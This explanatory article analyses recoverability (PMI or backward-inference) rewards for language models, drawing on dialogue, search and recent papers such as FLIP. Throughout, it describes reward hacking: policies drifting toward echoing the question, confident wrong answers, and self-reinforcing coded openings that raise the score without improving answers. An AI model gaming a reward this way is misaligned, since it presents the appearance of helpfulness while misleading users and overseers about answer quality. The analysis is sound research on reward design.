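# Rewarding answers from which the question can be recovered, and the problem of echoing

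## The idea and its origins in dialogue and search

A recoverability reward scores an answer by how well someone who sees only the answer could guess the question. Search researchers began ranking documents on this principle in 1998, and dialogue researchers adopted it in the mid-2010s to stop their models from giving bland replies. Since 2024, several groups have used it to select large language models' answers or to train the models, because it doesn't require people to judge the answers. The score doesn't measure whether an answer is right.

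Take the question "Why does the Moon always show the same face to the Earth?" and four replies to it.

| Kind of reply | Reply | What a reader would guess from the reply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same half always points at us. | The question, or something close to it |
| Generic | That's a good question. I don't know. | Nothing |
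| Topical but wrong | The Moon does not spin at all, so the side that faces the Earth never changes. | The question, or something close to it |
| Echo | You want to know why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth. Many people wonder about that. | The question, almost word for word |

The generic reply would fit almost any question, so it gives no clue to this one. The wrong reply is about as good a clue as the correct one, and the echo is the best clue even though it contains no answer. A reward that rises with recoverability therefore usefully ranks the generic reply last, but it also ranks the echo first. Whether such a reward is reliable depends on how often real models produce echoes or confident errors, and on whether they do so more often as selection or training pushes harder for a high score.

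Information theory can measure in bits how much a reply reveals about the question. Suppose that before seeing any reply, a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Moon question was the one asked, and after reading the correct reply, a one-in-four chance. The probability has risen 250,000-fold, which is about 18 bits on a base-2 logarithmic scale. This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question and the reply, and its average over all questions and replies is the mutual information. PMI is usually written as log [p(r|q)/p(r)], where q is the question and r is the reply. By Bayes' rule, this equals log [p(q|r)/p(q)]. The generic reply barely changes the reader's probability, so its PMI is close to zero.

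### Dialogue models that answered "I don't know"

The neural dialogue models of the mid-2010s learned from large collections of conversations, and training raised the probability of the reply a person had actually given to each message. In these collections, "I don't know" and "I'm OK" follow messages of every kind, while any one informative reply is rare. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) traces the models' dull replies to that imbalance. Because "I don't know" is a plausible reply to nearly every question, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) also notes, a system that looks for the most probable reply will often produce it.

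Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed scoring replies by mutual information instead, an objective they borrowed from speech recognition. They reasoned that "I don't know" is a probable reply to most questions, so it doesn't make any particular question probable.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, write a common form of the score as

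log p(r|q) + λ log p(q|r).

The first term comes from the ordinary dialogue model. The second comes from a backward model, which predicts the question from the response and can be trained the same way, with questions and responses swapped. The number λ sets the weight of the backward term.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose "I don't know" has a forward probability of 1 in 100 and a specific, sensible reply has a forward probability of 1 in 10,000. The dull reply scores higher on the forward term alone. Suppose also that the backward model gives the real question a probability of 1 in a million after the dull reply and 1 in 100 after the specific one. In base-10 logarithms, with λ = 1, the dull reply scores −2 − 6 = −8 and the specific reply scores −4 − 2 = −6, so the specific reply ranks first.

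Computing p(q|r) properly requires a complete response, and there are too many possible responses to try them all. The usual workaround is to generate candidates with the forward model and then rerank them with the backward term added. Candidates from the search methods of the time tended to resemble one another, so reranking sometimes made little difference.

In this original form, recoverability was one of two terms in the score. The forward term measured how likely the response was given the question, and a bare repetition of the question may score poorly on it. Several later methods score responses using only the backward term, which measures recoverability, and use the forward model to generate the candidates.

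### Ranking documents by the probability of the query

Search researchers had already developed a similar score. The established probabilistic methods estimated how likely a document was to be relevant to a query. In 1998 Ponte and Croft, in *A Language Modeling Approach to Information Retrieval*, instead ranked documents by the probability of the query given the document. They built a small language model (a probability distribution over words) for each document and estimated the probability that this model would produce the query.

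The simplest version of the calculation uses word counts. If a 200-word document contains "moon" six times and "face" twice, the query "moon face" has a probability of 6/200 × 2/200 = 0.0003, assuming that query words occur independently. Ponte and Croft used a more careful estimate, partly because the simple one gives a score of zero to any document that lacks a query word. The engine calculates the probability for every candidate document and ranks the documents by the result.

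Ponte and Croft expected that ranking documents by their probability of producing the query would find relevant ones. They reasoned that users have a fair idea of which words the documents they want will contain, and pick words that set those documents apart from the rest. They acknowledged that they were assuming this probability is correlated with relevance, and they did not try to model the connection. Every later recoverability reward rests on the same assumption, with "good answer" in place of "relevant document".

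Echoing is easier in dialogue than in search, because a dialogue model receives the question as input and can copy it into the answer. A search engine ranks texts that already exist, and most of their authors never saw the query.

### Selecting and training with a reward

The policy is the model that writes the responses. A reward is any number attached to a response, and there are two main ways to raise the reward of the policy's output.

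The simpler method is best-of-N, which samples N responses to the same question, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy. A larger N raises the expected score and selects more strongly for whatever the score favours.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for language models as a one-step problem in which the policy receives a question, writes a response and gets a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. As in best-of-N, only differences between responses to the same question matter, so it does no harm if one question is harder to guess than another whatever the response.

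Training hard on an imperfect reward can ruin a model. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) warns that over-optimising its own objective can produce "gibberish", and calls this a common problem in training from human feedback too. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the new policy than under the old one. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The divergence also roughly measures optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection or training has pushed the policy in pursuit of a higher score.

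### Three ways of measuring recoverability

The most direct measure is the log-probability, log p(q|r), that a backward model assigns to the real question given the reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used it to rerank replies from *DialoGPT*, a dialogue model trained on Reddit threads. Their backward model was a second model of the same size. Dull replies score low because they could follow many messages, so each message gets only a small share of the probability.

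Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, applied the measure to large language models and built the backward model in two ways. They prompted an ordinary model to produce a question that fits the given answer, and they trained another model from scratch on text in reverse order, so that it predicts each previous word and processes answers before questions. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, also trained reversed models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and combined the backward probability with the forward one, much as the dialogue researchers had done. All these versions need access to the scoring model's probabilities.

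A second measure needs only text. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call FLIP. They show a language model only the response, ask it to infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it, and compare this guess with the real instruction. They score the match with word-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the guess's words that also occur in the real instruction) and recall (the share of the real instruction's words that also occur in the guess). This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Before counting, the scoring program converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

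Suppose, using a pair of instructions from Wang and colleagues, that the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the guess is "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". After the clean-up, the real instruction has six words (list, three, causes, of, french, revolution) and the guess has nine (give, overview, of, french, revolution, focusing, on, its, causes). They share four words (causes, of, french, revolution), so precision is 4/9, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8/15, or 0.53.

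Wang and colleagues see the loss of nearly half the score as a merit. The guessed instruction suggests that the response was a general overview when the user wanted a list of three. Measures based on similarity of meaning might rate the two instructions as nearly the same, and they also tend to place "New York City" close to "Los Angeles". In the team's tests, plain F1 did better on average than seven alternatives.

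However, counting shared words can give a better guess a lower score. Suppose the response did list three causes, and the scoring model guessed "What were three reasons for the French Revolution?" This guess is closer to what the user wanted than the looser guess, but it has seven words after the clean-up and shares only three with the original. Its F1 is therefore 6/13, or 0.46, which is lower than the looser guess's score. The surest way to get a score of 1 is for the guess to use the user's own words, and a response that contains those words makes such a guess easier.

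The remaining measure compares the response with responses to other questions, without requiring a model to guess anything. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) sample one response to the real prompt and another to a random, unrelated prompt, then train the model to prefer the first as a reply to the real prompt. They show that the reward implicit in this training is the PMI between prompt and response, as estimated by the starting model. Fränken and colleagues had earlier done something similar with written principles instead of questions. They computed the probability of each response under several sets of principles, and trained the model to make each response more probable under the set used to generate it than under the others.

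How hard it is to score well on a contrastive measure depends on the other questions in the comparison. If a response has some probability under its own question and practically none under seven others, its probability under the right question is almost eight times the average over all eight. It therefore scores almost log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for a group of that size. If the right question is about the Moon and the other seven are about cooking and football, any remark about the Moon will score close to that maximum. It is much harder to score well when a backward model has to produce the exact wording of the question from the response.

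### Why anyone would want it as an alignment reward

Developers use alignment rewards to bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want, but the usual sources of these rewards are expensive or narrow. Human preference labels require people to compare responses, and Yerram and colleagues describe the resulting data as costly to acquire or noisy. Automatic checkers work where a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics, but are of little use for a request for advice. Other methods compare the response with a reference answer or mark it against a rubric, which somebody has to write. A second language model can also act as judge, but Wang and colleagues found that small models judge badly.

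Recoverability needs no labels, only the response and the question, which every request already includes. *Self-Questioning Language Models* lists other rewards that need no labels, including majority voting among a model's own answers and measures of how spread out its predictions are. Those reward agreement or confidence, whereas recoverability rewards a link between the response and what the user asked, which is at least part of what people mean by a helpful answer.

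The case for rewarding answers that reveal their question starts from an intuition described by Wang and colleagues, that a reader should be able to infer the query from a good response if it is long and detailed enough. Length matters because "Paris" may be a perfect answer, but nobody could infer the question from it. The researchers therefore left one-word answers out of their tests, along with unsafe requests, where the right response is a refusal.

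But even where the intuition holds, it implies only that one can infer the question from a good response. Rewarding recoverability assumes the converse, that a response from which one can infer the question is good. The echo about the Moon is a counterexample, and so is the claim that the Moon does not spin. Wang and colleagues grant that recoverability is only a proxy for quality. They compare it to BLEU, which scores machine translations by their overlap with a human translation, and argue that such proxies are valuable to the extent that they work reliably in practice.

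## Theory: what the reward favours as optimisation gets stronger

A little algebra shows which responses a recoverability reward favours and how quickly echoes spread as selection or training gets stronger.

### Why generic answers score low

Bayes' rule links the probability of the question given the response to the probability of the response given the question:

log p(q|r) = log p(r|q) − log p(r) + log p(q).

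The last term is the same for every response to a given question, so it can't affect their ranking. The other two terms make up the PMI, so ranking responses to one question by log p(q|r) is the same as ranking them by PMI.

The quantity p(r) is the response's average probability across all the questions people ask. Suppose a policy replies "I don't know" one time in 100, whatever the subject. Then p(r|q) and p(r) are both 1/100, so the PMI is zero even though the reply is common. Now suppose a particular explanation of the Moon's rotation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the Moon question and 1 in a billion on average. As a reply to that question, it is a hundred times rarer than "I don't know", but it is 100,000 times more likely there than on average, so its PMI is about 17 bits.

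PMI has a ceiling, because p(q|r) can't exceed 1. The Moon question has a prior probability of one in a million, so its ceiling is about 20 bits, and the correct reply scores 18. The scores of replies that are plainly about the Moon's rotation, right or wrong, therefore differ by only a few bits. Replies gain those bits by revealing which of several similar questions the user asked, and in what words.

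The identity is exact only if all its terms come from one joint distribution of questions and responses. Most methods use a separate backward model, whose implicit reply frequencies come from its own training text, so its ranking of replies only approximates a ranking by the policy's PMI.

### The most a response can reveal

Averaged over all questions and responses, PMI becomes the mutual information:

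I(Q;R) = H(Q) − H(Q|R) ≤ H(Q).

Here H(Q), the entropy of the question, is the average number of bits a reader needs to identify the question before seeing the response. H(Q|R) is the average number still needed after seeing the response. Since H(Q|R) can't be negative, the mutual information can't exceed H(Q), and it reaches that maximum when every response fits only one question.

Suppose users ask 1,024 questions equally often, so that H(Q) is 10 bits. A policy can reach the full 10 bits by applying to each question any rule that a reader could reverse. It could copy the question, replace every letter with the next letter of the alphabet, or translate the question into Finnish, as long as no two questions have the same translation.

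A policy that gives short, correct answers to every question can score lower than one that answers none, because different questions can share an answer. "Paris" is the right answer to both "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" If each answer fits four of the 1,024 questions, the reader still needs 2 bits to identify the question, so the policy scores only 8 bits. It would still score 8 if it swapped "Paris" and "Rome" in all its answers, because the swap doesn't change how much each answer reveals about the question.

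Correct answers can also reach the maximum reward. "The capital of France is Paris" identifies its question about as well as a copy of the question does. Responses that reveal the question equally well get the same reward whether or not they are correct, so good and bad policies can share the top score. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

The bound also assumes that the backward model decodes answers using the rule the policy follows. A fixed backward model that was never trained on the letter-shifting cipher might score answers written in it near zero, but any capable language model can recover the question from a copy or a translation.

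### Training with a KL penalty

For a single question, let p₀(r) be the starting policy's probability of response r, s(r) the response's score and β the weight of the KL penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, quote the standard solution:

p*(r) = p₀(r) × exp(s(r)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to get s(r) = β log [p*(r)/p₀(r)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the score turns the training objective, for any policy π, into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from p*. That divergence is zero when π equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* achieves the maximum.

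For a recoverability reward, s(r) is log p(q|r), and the exponential turns the logarithm back into a probability:

new policy ∝ old policy × p(q|r)^α, with α = 1/β.

Yerram and colleagues state this result as a lemma, using a cap on the divergence instead of a penalty. A looser cap or a weaker penalty means a larger α. They contrast this with using the policy's own log p(r|q) as the reward, which raises the old policy to the power 1 + α. This is equivalent to sampling at a lower temperature, so it only makes the most probable responses more probable. Backward scoring can promote responses that the policy rarely writes, including both specific answers and echoes.

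An example with invented numbers shows how the balance changes. Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.60, a generic one with probability 0.30, a topical but wrong one with probability 0.099 and an echo with probability 0.001, and the backward model gives the real question a probability of 0.05 after a correct or wrong answer, 0.0001 after a generic answer and 0.90 after an echo. At α = 1, multiplying each starting probability by its recoverability gives 0.03, 0.00003, 0.00495 and 0.0009. Dividing these by their sum, 0.03588, gives the new policy. The last column of the table shows how far the policy has moved, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

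| α | Correct | Generic | Topical but wrong | Echo | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 83.6% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 58.7% | under 0.1% | 9.7% | 31.7% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 9.2% | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 89.3% | 5.9 |

Mild pressure improves this policy by shifting probability from generic replies to the other kinds. The share of correct answers peaks at about 84% near α = 0.7. Beyond that point, hardly any generic replies remain, and further pressure mostly moves probability to the echo. An echo is 18 times as recoverable as a correct answer but starts out 600 times rarer, so it becomes the more common of the two once 18^α exceeds 600, at α ≈ 2.2.

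The ratio of correct to wrong answers is about six to one in every row. The question is equally recoverable from both kinds, so stronger optimisation cannot favour correct answers over wrong ones. At α = 1, the policy gives more wrong answers than it did at the start.

Making echoes rarer offers limited protection. If the starting policy echoed once in a million responses instead of once in a thousand, the echo would still overtake the correct answer at α ≈ 4.6. Raising the recoverability of ordinary answers from 0.05 to 0.5 would help more, moving the crossover to α ≈ 10.9.

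The example also leaves out responses that restate the question and then answer it. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's responses do this correctly, as part of the 60% that are correct, and that they are as recoverable as a bare echo. They start out 20 times as common as bare echoes and remain so however strong the optimisation. At α = 3 they make up about 95% of the output and bare echoes about 5%, so the policy is repetitive but still mostly correct. If the added answer slightly obscured the question, lowering recoverability from 0.90 to 0.85, bare echoes would become as common only at α ≈ 52. Whether strong optimisation ruins a policy or only makes it wordy may therefore depend on how often the starting policy restates a question and answers it, compared with how often it restates a question and stops. The reward doesn't control that ratio.

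### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N can't return a response that the policy never sampled. An echo that appears once in 1,000 samples will be in 1.6% of draws of 16 (1 − 0.999^16), 9.5% of draws of 100 and 63% of draws of 1,000. The echo has the highest score, so best-of-N returns it whenever it is sampled. With the same invented figures, best-of-N returns a correct answer about 84% of the time at N = 16 and 32% of the time at N = 1,000.

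Beirami and colleagues give the general formula for best-of-N. If F(r) is the chance that a random sample scores no higher than r, and F⁻(r) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-N returns r with probability F(r)^N − F⁻(r)^N when no two responses tie. Best-of-N can therefore make a response at most N times as probable as before, so 16 samples can raise an echo rate of 0.1% to at most 1.6%. Training has no such limit, and at α = 2 in the table, the echo is already 317 times as common as at the start.

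The best-of-N formula uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the echo's lead in score makes no difference. Under a KL penalty, the size of that lead determines how fast the echo's probability grows as optimisation gets stronger.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Researchers usually treat this upper bound as the actual divergence when they compare selection with training. The bound is close to the actual divergence when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice, but it can be far too high. For a policy with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit. In the four-way example, where many responses tie, the divergence is about 0.4 nats at N = 16 and 3.8 at N = 1,000. Choosing the best of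 16 therefore moves that policy about as far as training at α = 1, and produces a similar number of echoes.

Keeping the forward model's probability in the score gives some protection against echoing. Yin and colleagues score a response by (1 − λ) log p(r|q) + λ log p(q|r). By Bayes' rule this equals log p(r|q) − λ log p(r) plus a constant, so λ sets the size of the penalty on replies that are common across all questions. When λ is 1, the score measures only recoverability. If each of the four kinds in the example were a single reply, the correct answer would rank first when λ is below about 0.69, and the echo would rank first when λ is above it.

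### Over-optimisation of other rewards

The rise and fall of correct answers in the example resembles what researchers have measured with learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) couldn't afford enough human judgements to trace the whole curve, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

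The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The formulas d(a − bd) for best-of-N and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning fitted the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a reflects the early gains and b reflects how quickly they fade. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

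Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. Both remedies help when the proxy estimates the gold score poorly, but they wouldn't remove the echo's advantage. The mutual-information bound applies to the exact value of p(q|r), so even a perfect backward model would give an echo the top score.

They also considered a proxy equal to the true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but under fairly mild assumptions true quality still rises with the proxy. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as a different kind of response getting the highest scores, as echoes would.

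A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that their policies reached at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. In the four-way example, the best place to stop is near α = 0.7, but finding it requires a measure of correctness, and a recoverability reward is appealing because it doesn't need one.

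*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods often exploit response length, but correcting for length in the objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. By analogy, a filter for verbatim copies might not stop other kinds of echoing.

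More recently, Wang and colleagues tested a reward much closer to recoverability. As a baseline for FLIP, they scored each response by its word overlap with the instruction, without asking a model to guess the instruction. A verbatim copy gets a perfect score. They sampled up to 16 responses from Tulu 3 models with 8 billion parameters and kept the one with the most overlap. On Human Interest, a set of synthetic questions on subjects such as electric cars and PhD applications, the quality score fell at every step, from 30.0 with one sample to 24.7 with 16. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 58.7% with two samples, then fell to 52.3% with 16. That net drop is only five of the 300 instructions tested, so the steady decline on Human Interest is the stronger evidence. Sixteen samples amount to at most 1.8 nats of optimisation pressure,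 far less than Gao and colleagues explored. FLIP's own score didn't produce this decline over the same range.

### When a wrong answer is harder to trace to its question

The example assumed that a wrong answer reveals the question as well as a correct one does. Yerram and colleagues prove a theorem for a setting where this is false. Questions and answers are strings of a fixed length, and each question has a set of true answers. The forward model sometimes mistakes a question for one that differs in a single position, and gives a true answer to that other question. The backward model similarly confuses answers that differ in one position. The theorem is that, if true answers to different questions always differ in more than one position, training on the backward score with any α above zero removes every wrong answer.

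Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the forward model answers as if they had asked about Austria, with "Vienna, on the Danube" instead of "Canberra, chosen in 1908". Given the Vienna reply, the backward model assigns the Australian question a nonzero probability only if some true answer to that question is at most one word away from the reply. The theorem assumes that none is, so the probability is zero. The new policy multiplies the reply's old probability by a power of this zero, so it never gives that reply to the Australian question.

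The proof is sound, but every response in its model is a true answer to some question, so the only possible mistake is answering the wrong question. This excludes false statements such as "The Moon does not spin at all", as well as echoes and generic replies. The assumption about distance also excludes "Paris", which answers several questions, and it fails for one-word answers in general, since "Vienna" and "Canberra" differ in only one position. Yerram and colleagues call the assumptions stylised and say that they may not hold in practice.

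Yin and colleagues offer a more general proposition. Suppose the forward model considers a correct response and a hallucinated one (one that contains made-up material) about equally probable. If the backward model gives the question a lower probability after the hallucinated response, then the combined score ranks the correct response higher for any λ above zero. The proof is short: the forward terms are approximately equal, so the backward terms decide the order, and the correct response has the larger backward term by assumption. However, this is guaranteed for every λ only if the forward terms are exactly equal, because when λ is very small, a slight difference between them can outweigh the backward terms.

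The argument therefore depends on its premise, which Yin and colleagues call posterior degradation and treat as a hypothesis to test. They reason that a hallucinated chain of reasoning includes steps that don't follow from the problem, which makes the problem harder to reconstruct. This is plausible when a solution ignores a condition, as in one of their cases, where it overlooks that a download has to restart. It is much less plausible for an arithmetic error. In one of their demonstrations, the backward model is given "She eats 3 eggs every day. 7 days in a week. 3*7 = 21" and produces a question about how many eggs a cat eats in a week. If the last line had been "3*7 = 24", the question would have been about as easy to guess.

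They also argue that backward scoring should be good at telling correct from hallucinated responses because responses are usually longer and more varied than questions. This argument relies on the identity H(R|Q) − H(Q|R) = H(R) − H(Q). When responses have the higher entropy, guessing the question from the response involves less uncertainty than predicting the response from the question. But a wrong answer can leave the reader just as certain of the question as a correct one, as happens with the policy that swaps "Paris" and "Rome".

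Li, Fan and colleagues argue in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) that PMI measures association, not correctness. Their paper is about scoring descriptions of images, but the argument applies to any context and response. They describe a response by its topic and by whether it is correct, and assume that the same fraction of responses is correct in every context and on every topic. Suppose 90% of replies to the Moon question are about the Moon's rotation, compared with 0.1% of replies in general, and 80% of replies on any topic are correct. The question then makes a correct reply about the Moon's rotation 0.72/0.0008 = 900 times more likely than usual, and an incorrect one 0.18/0.0002 = 900 times more likely. The accuracy rate cancels, so both replies score 9.8 bits.

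The theorems disagree because they make different assumptions about which other questions receive the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of answering "pandas" when asked which animal symbolises the United States, which may lead the guessing model to infer a question about China. Suppose these are the only two questions, asked equally often. The policy always answers "panda" for China, and for the United States it answers "bald eagle" 80% of the time and "panda" 20% of the time. For the American question, "bald eagle" has a PMI of log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit, and "panda" has a PMI of log₂(0.2/0.6), or about −1.6 bits. The wrong answer scores lower on recoverability because "panda" is the right answer to the question about China.

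The ranking can also go the other way, with a mistake scoring above the correct answer. Suppose there are four equally common questions, all with the answer "Paris", and the policy gets three of them right every time. On the fourth, which asks for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. "Lyon" then has a PMI of 2 bits, because it occurs after only one question, while "Paris" scores slightly below zero. This assumes that the backward model reflects how often the policy gives each answer to each question. One trained on general text might predict some other question from "Lyon".

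Recoverability can therefore detect replies that answer a different question, but it cannot systematically detect false replies to the right question. Li and colleagues show that it would help to train on comparisons between each response and a copy with a changed fact, because the topic stays the same and only correctness varies. In their model, when 80% of the originals are correct, this gives correct responses an advantage of log 4 over incorrect ones on the same topic.

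### Scoring a guessed question

FLIP replaces the probability of the question with the word overlap (F1) between the real question and one guess. Wang and colleagues justify using a single guess by assuming that a sufficiently detailed response makes one question far more probable than the rest, and that small changes to the guess hardly affect the overlap. With a KL penalty, the best policy becomes

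new policy ∝ old policy × exp(F1/β).

F1 always lies between 0 and 1, so training can't raise one response relative to another by more than a factor of exp(1/β). A log-probability has no lower limit, which is why the generic replies vanish so quickly in the table. Suppose that in the four-way example the guess has an F1 of 0.5 after a correct or wrong answer and 1 after an echo. As the penalty weakens, the echo overtakes the correct answer when exp(0.5/β) = 600, or at β ≈ 0.08. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on FLIP, they set the penalty to zero, so only the training algorithm and the length of the run limited how far the policy could move.

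Relying on one guess also creates thresholds. If a response makes the real question 40% probable and its nearest rival 35%, the most probable guess is exactly right and the score is 1. If the percentages are swapped, the score drops to the rival's overlap with the real question. Once the real question is the top guess, making it more obvious gains nothing, so a good answer can tie with an echo. Such ties are rare in practice, because few answers reveal the user's exact wording. Wang and colleagues argue that the guessing model works from the substance of a response rather than repeating an instruction it finds there. To the extent that this is true, a bare echo would score below 1 and would overtake good answers later.

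### Freezing the model that defines the score

If the policy's own probabilities define the PMI, the reward changes as the policy does. Suppose there are two equally common questions, and the policy begins half of its replies to each with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", so neither word reveals which question was asked. Chance variation in training then moves the policy to 60% "Sure" after the first question and 40% after the second. "Sure" now earns log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits after the first question. Training on this reward widens the difference, which makes the word more informative and raises the reward again. This can continue until each question has its own opening word, which earns a full bit, even though the answers are no better than before.

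Nam and colleagues avoid this by computing the PMI under the starting model, which doesn't change. "Sure" and "Certainly" then earn nothing, however the policy comes to use them. A private code also earns little, because the starting model should give it about the same probability whatever the question. By Bayes' rule, the best policy under this reward and a KL penalty has the same form as in Yerram and colleagues' lemma, except that the starting model's implied p(q|r) replaces that of a separate backward model.

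They expected the changing version to invite reward hacking, and compared the two on personalisation, where a model has to adapt its answers to a particular user. The frozen version had the higher win rate in all 15 combinations of five models and three data sets. This fits their explanation, but other differences between the two versions could also explain the result. They trained the frozen version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a prepared set of response pairs, and the changing version with reinforcement learning. For the frozen version, they also reported the best result from several ways of choosing the rejected responses.

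Freezing the model doesn't remove the incentive to echo. If the starting model echoes the Moon question once in 1,000 replies to it and never writes the same words after any other question, the echo has the maximum PMI of 20 bits. Training on prepared pairs may still give the policy little chance to learn to echo. Nam and colleagues' preferred responses are samples from the starting model, so at that rate a data set of 7,000 pairs would contain only about seven echoes. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the updated policy, so each increase in echoing produces more echoes to reward.

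## Tests on answers already labelled good or bad

If the theory is right, a recoverability score should be low for a response that answers a different question, but often high for a false answer to the right one. Researchers can test this on responses that people or benchmark designers have already marked as better or worse. They score every response to a question and count how often the one labelled best gets the highest score. These tests don't use the score for selection or training, so they measure how good it is before a policy can exploit it.

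### Staying on topic and being right

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP, which compares a guessed instruction with the real one by word overlap, on 1,313 items from RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models. Each item has an instruction and four responses written by various language models, and one response is marked as the best. FLIP scores each response separately and gets the item right if the marked response scores highest. Random picking would be right 25% of the time. To guess the instruction, the team used thirteen small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters and six larger ones with 12 to 32 billion.

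| Part of the benchmark | What the best response does | FLIP with 13 small models | FLIP with six larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Stays on the topic of the request | 59.6% | 70.3% |
| Factuality | Avoids false statements | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Math | Solves the problem correctly | 27.2% | 26.3% |
| Precise instruction following | Obeys exact constraints, such as an emoji after every sentence | 23.3% | 24.5% |

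FLIP is good at spotting off-topic responses. On Factuality, it ranked the accurate response first in only about three items out of ten, which is close to chance. Larger guessing models raised accuracy on Focus by more than ten points but did not raise it on Factuality or Math. If the small models had failed on Factuality because they were bad at guessing instructions, the larger ones should have done better there too. This pattern fits the argument that the question can be recovered about as well from a false answer as from a true one, as long as the answer addresses the right question.

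FLIP does detect some errors, however. Wang and colleagues count as mistakes both ties and outputs that their program can't parse, which lowers every figure in the table. When they left those cases out, the small models scored 30.7% on Factuality and 39.8% on Math, although the remaining items may have been easier.

Their examples show how an error in a response can change the guessed instruction. In one, the instruction was to list 20 animated films from the 1990s. The worse response included *Monsters, Inc.* (2001) and *Treasure Planet* (2002), and the guessed instruction was to list popular animated films released between 1991 and 2005. Its F1 was 0.186, against 0.381 for the better list. The worse list also included two live-action films, *Matilda* and *Flubber*, but the guessed instruction was still for animated films.

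The maths example is similar. The problem asked how many billions of protons must be converted into energy to release 63.1 joules. The worse response did the physics correctly but didn't convert its final answer into billions. The guess based on it left out the unit and scored 0.375, while the guess based on the better response mentioned the unit and scored 0.419. An arithmetic slip would probably not have affected the guess in this way.

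FLIP gives only a modest penalty even to the answer "pandas" for the animal that symbolises the United States, the example Wang and colleagues cite as proof that it is sensitive to facts. Suppose the real question is "What animal symbolizes the United States?" and the guess is "What animal symbolizes China?" After the clean-up, the questions have five and four words and share three, so F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. A correct answer would score lower than this if it led the guessing model to phrase the question very differently.

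### How far FLIP beats judges

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reports as its headline result that FLIP outperforms language-model judges by 79.6%. Wang and colleagues prompted the same 13 small models to judge the responses by scoring each one, choosing the best of all four, or comparing them in pairs. The average accuracies of these methods were 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%, against 34.5% for FLIP. FLIP's relative gains were therefore 99.4%, 64.3% and 75.1%, which average 79.6%. Its absolute gains were 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points.

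All three kinds of judge did worse than random picking, which shows that much of their error came from something other than poor judgement. The smallest OLMo 2 model, comparing responses in pairs, scored 1.7%. Pairwise judging takes several comparisons per item, and a single unreadable verdict fails the whole item. Wang and colleagues defend this scoring rule by arguing that a reward model is useless in practice if its output can't be read. They also found that many of the unreadable outputs were ties or statements that the model lacked the knowledge to choose.

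When only readable outputs are counted, FLIP's lead over the best judging method shrinks to 5.9 points (40.2% against 34.3%), and its mean relative gain over the three judging methods falls from about 80% to about 30%. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from Focus, where FLIP scored 61.3% and the best judging method scored 40.8%. FLIP led by one point on Factuality and about two on Math, and trailed by half a point on precise instructions.

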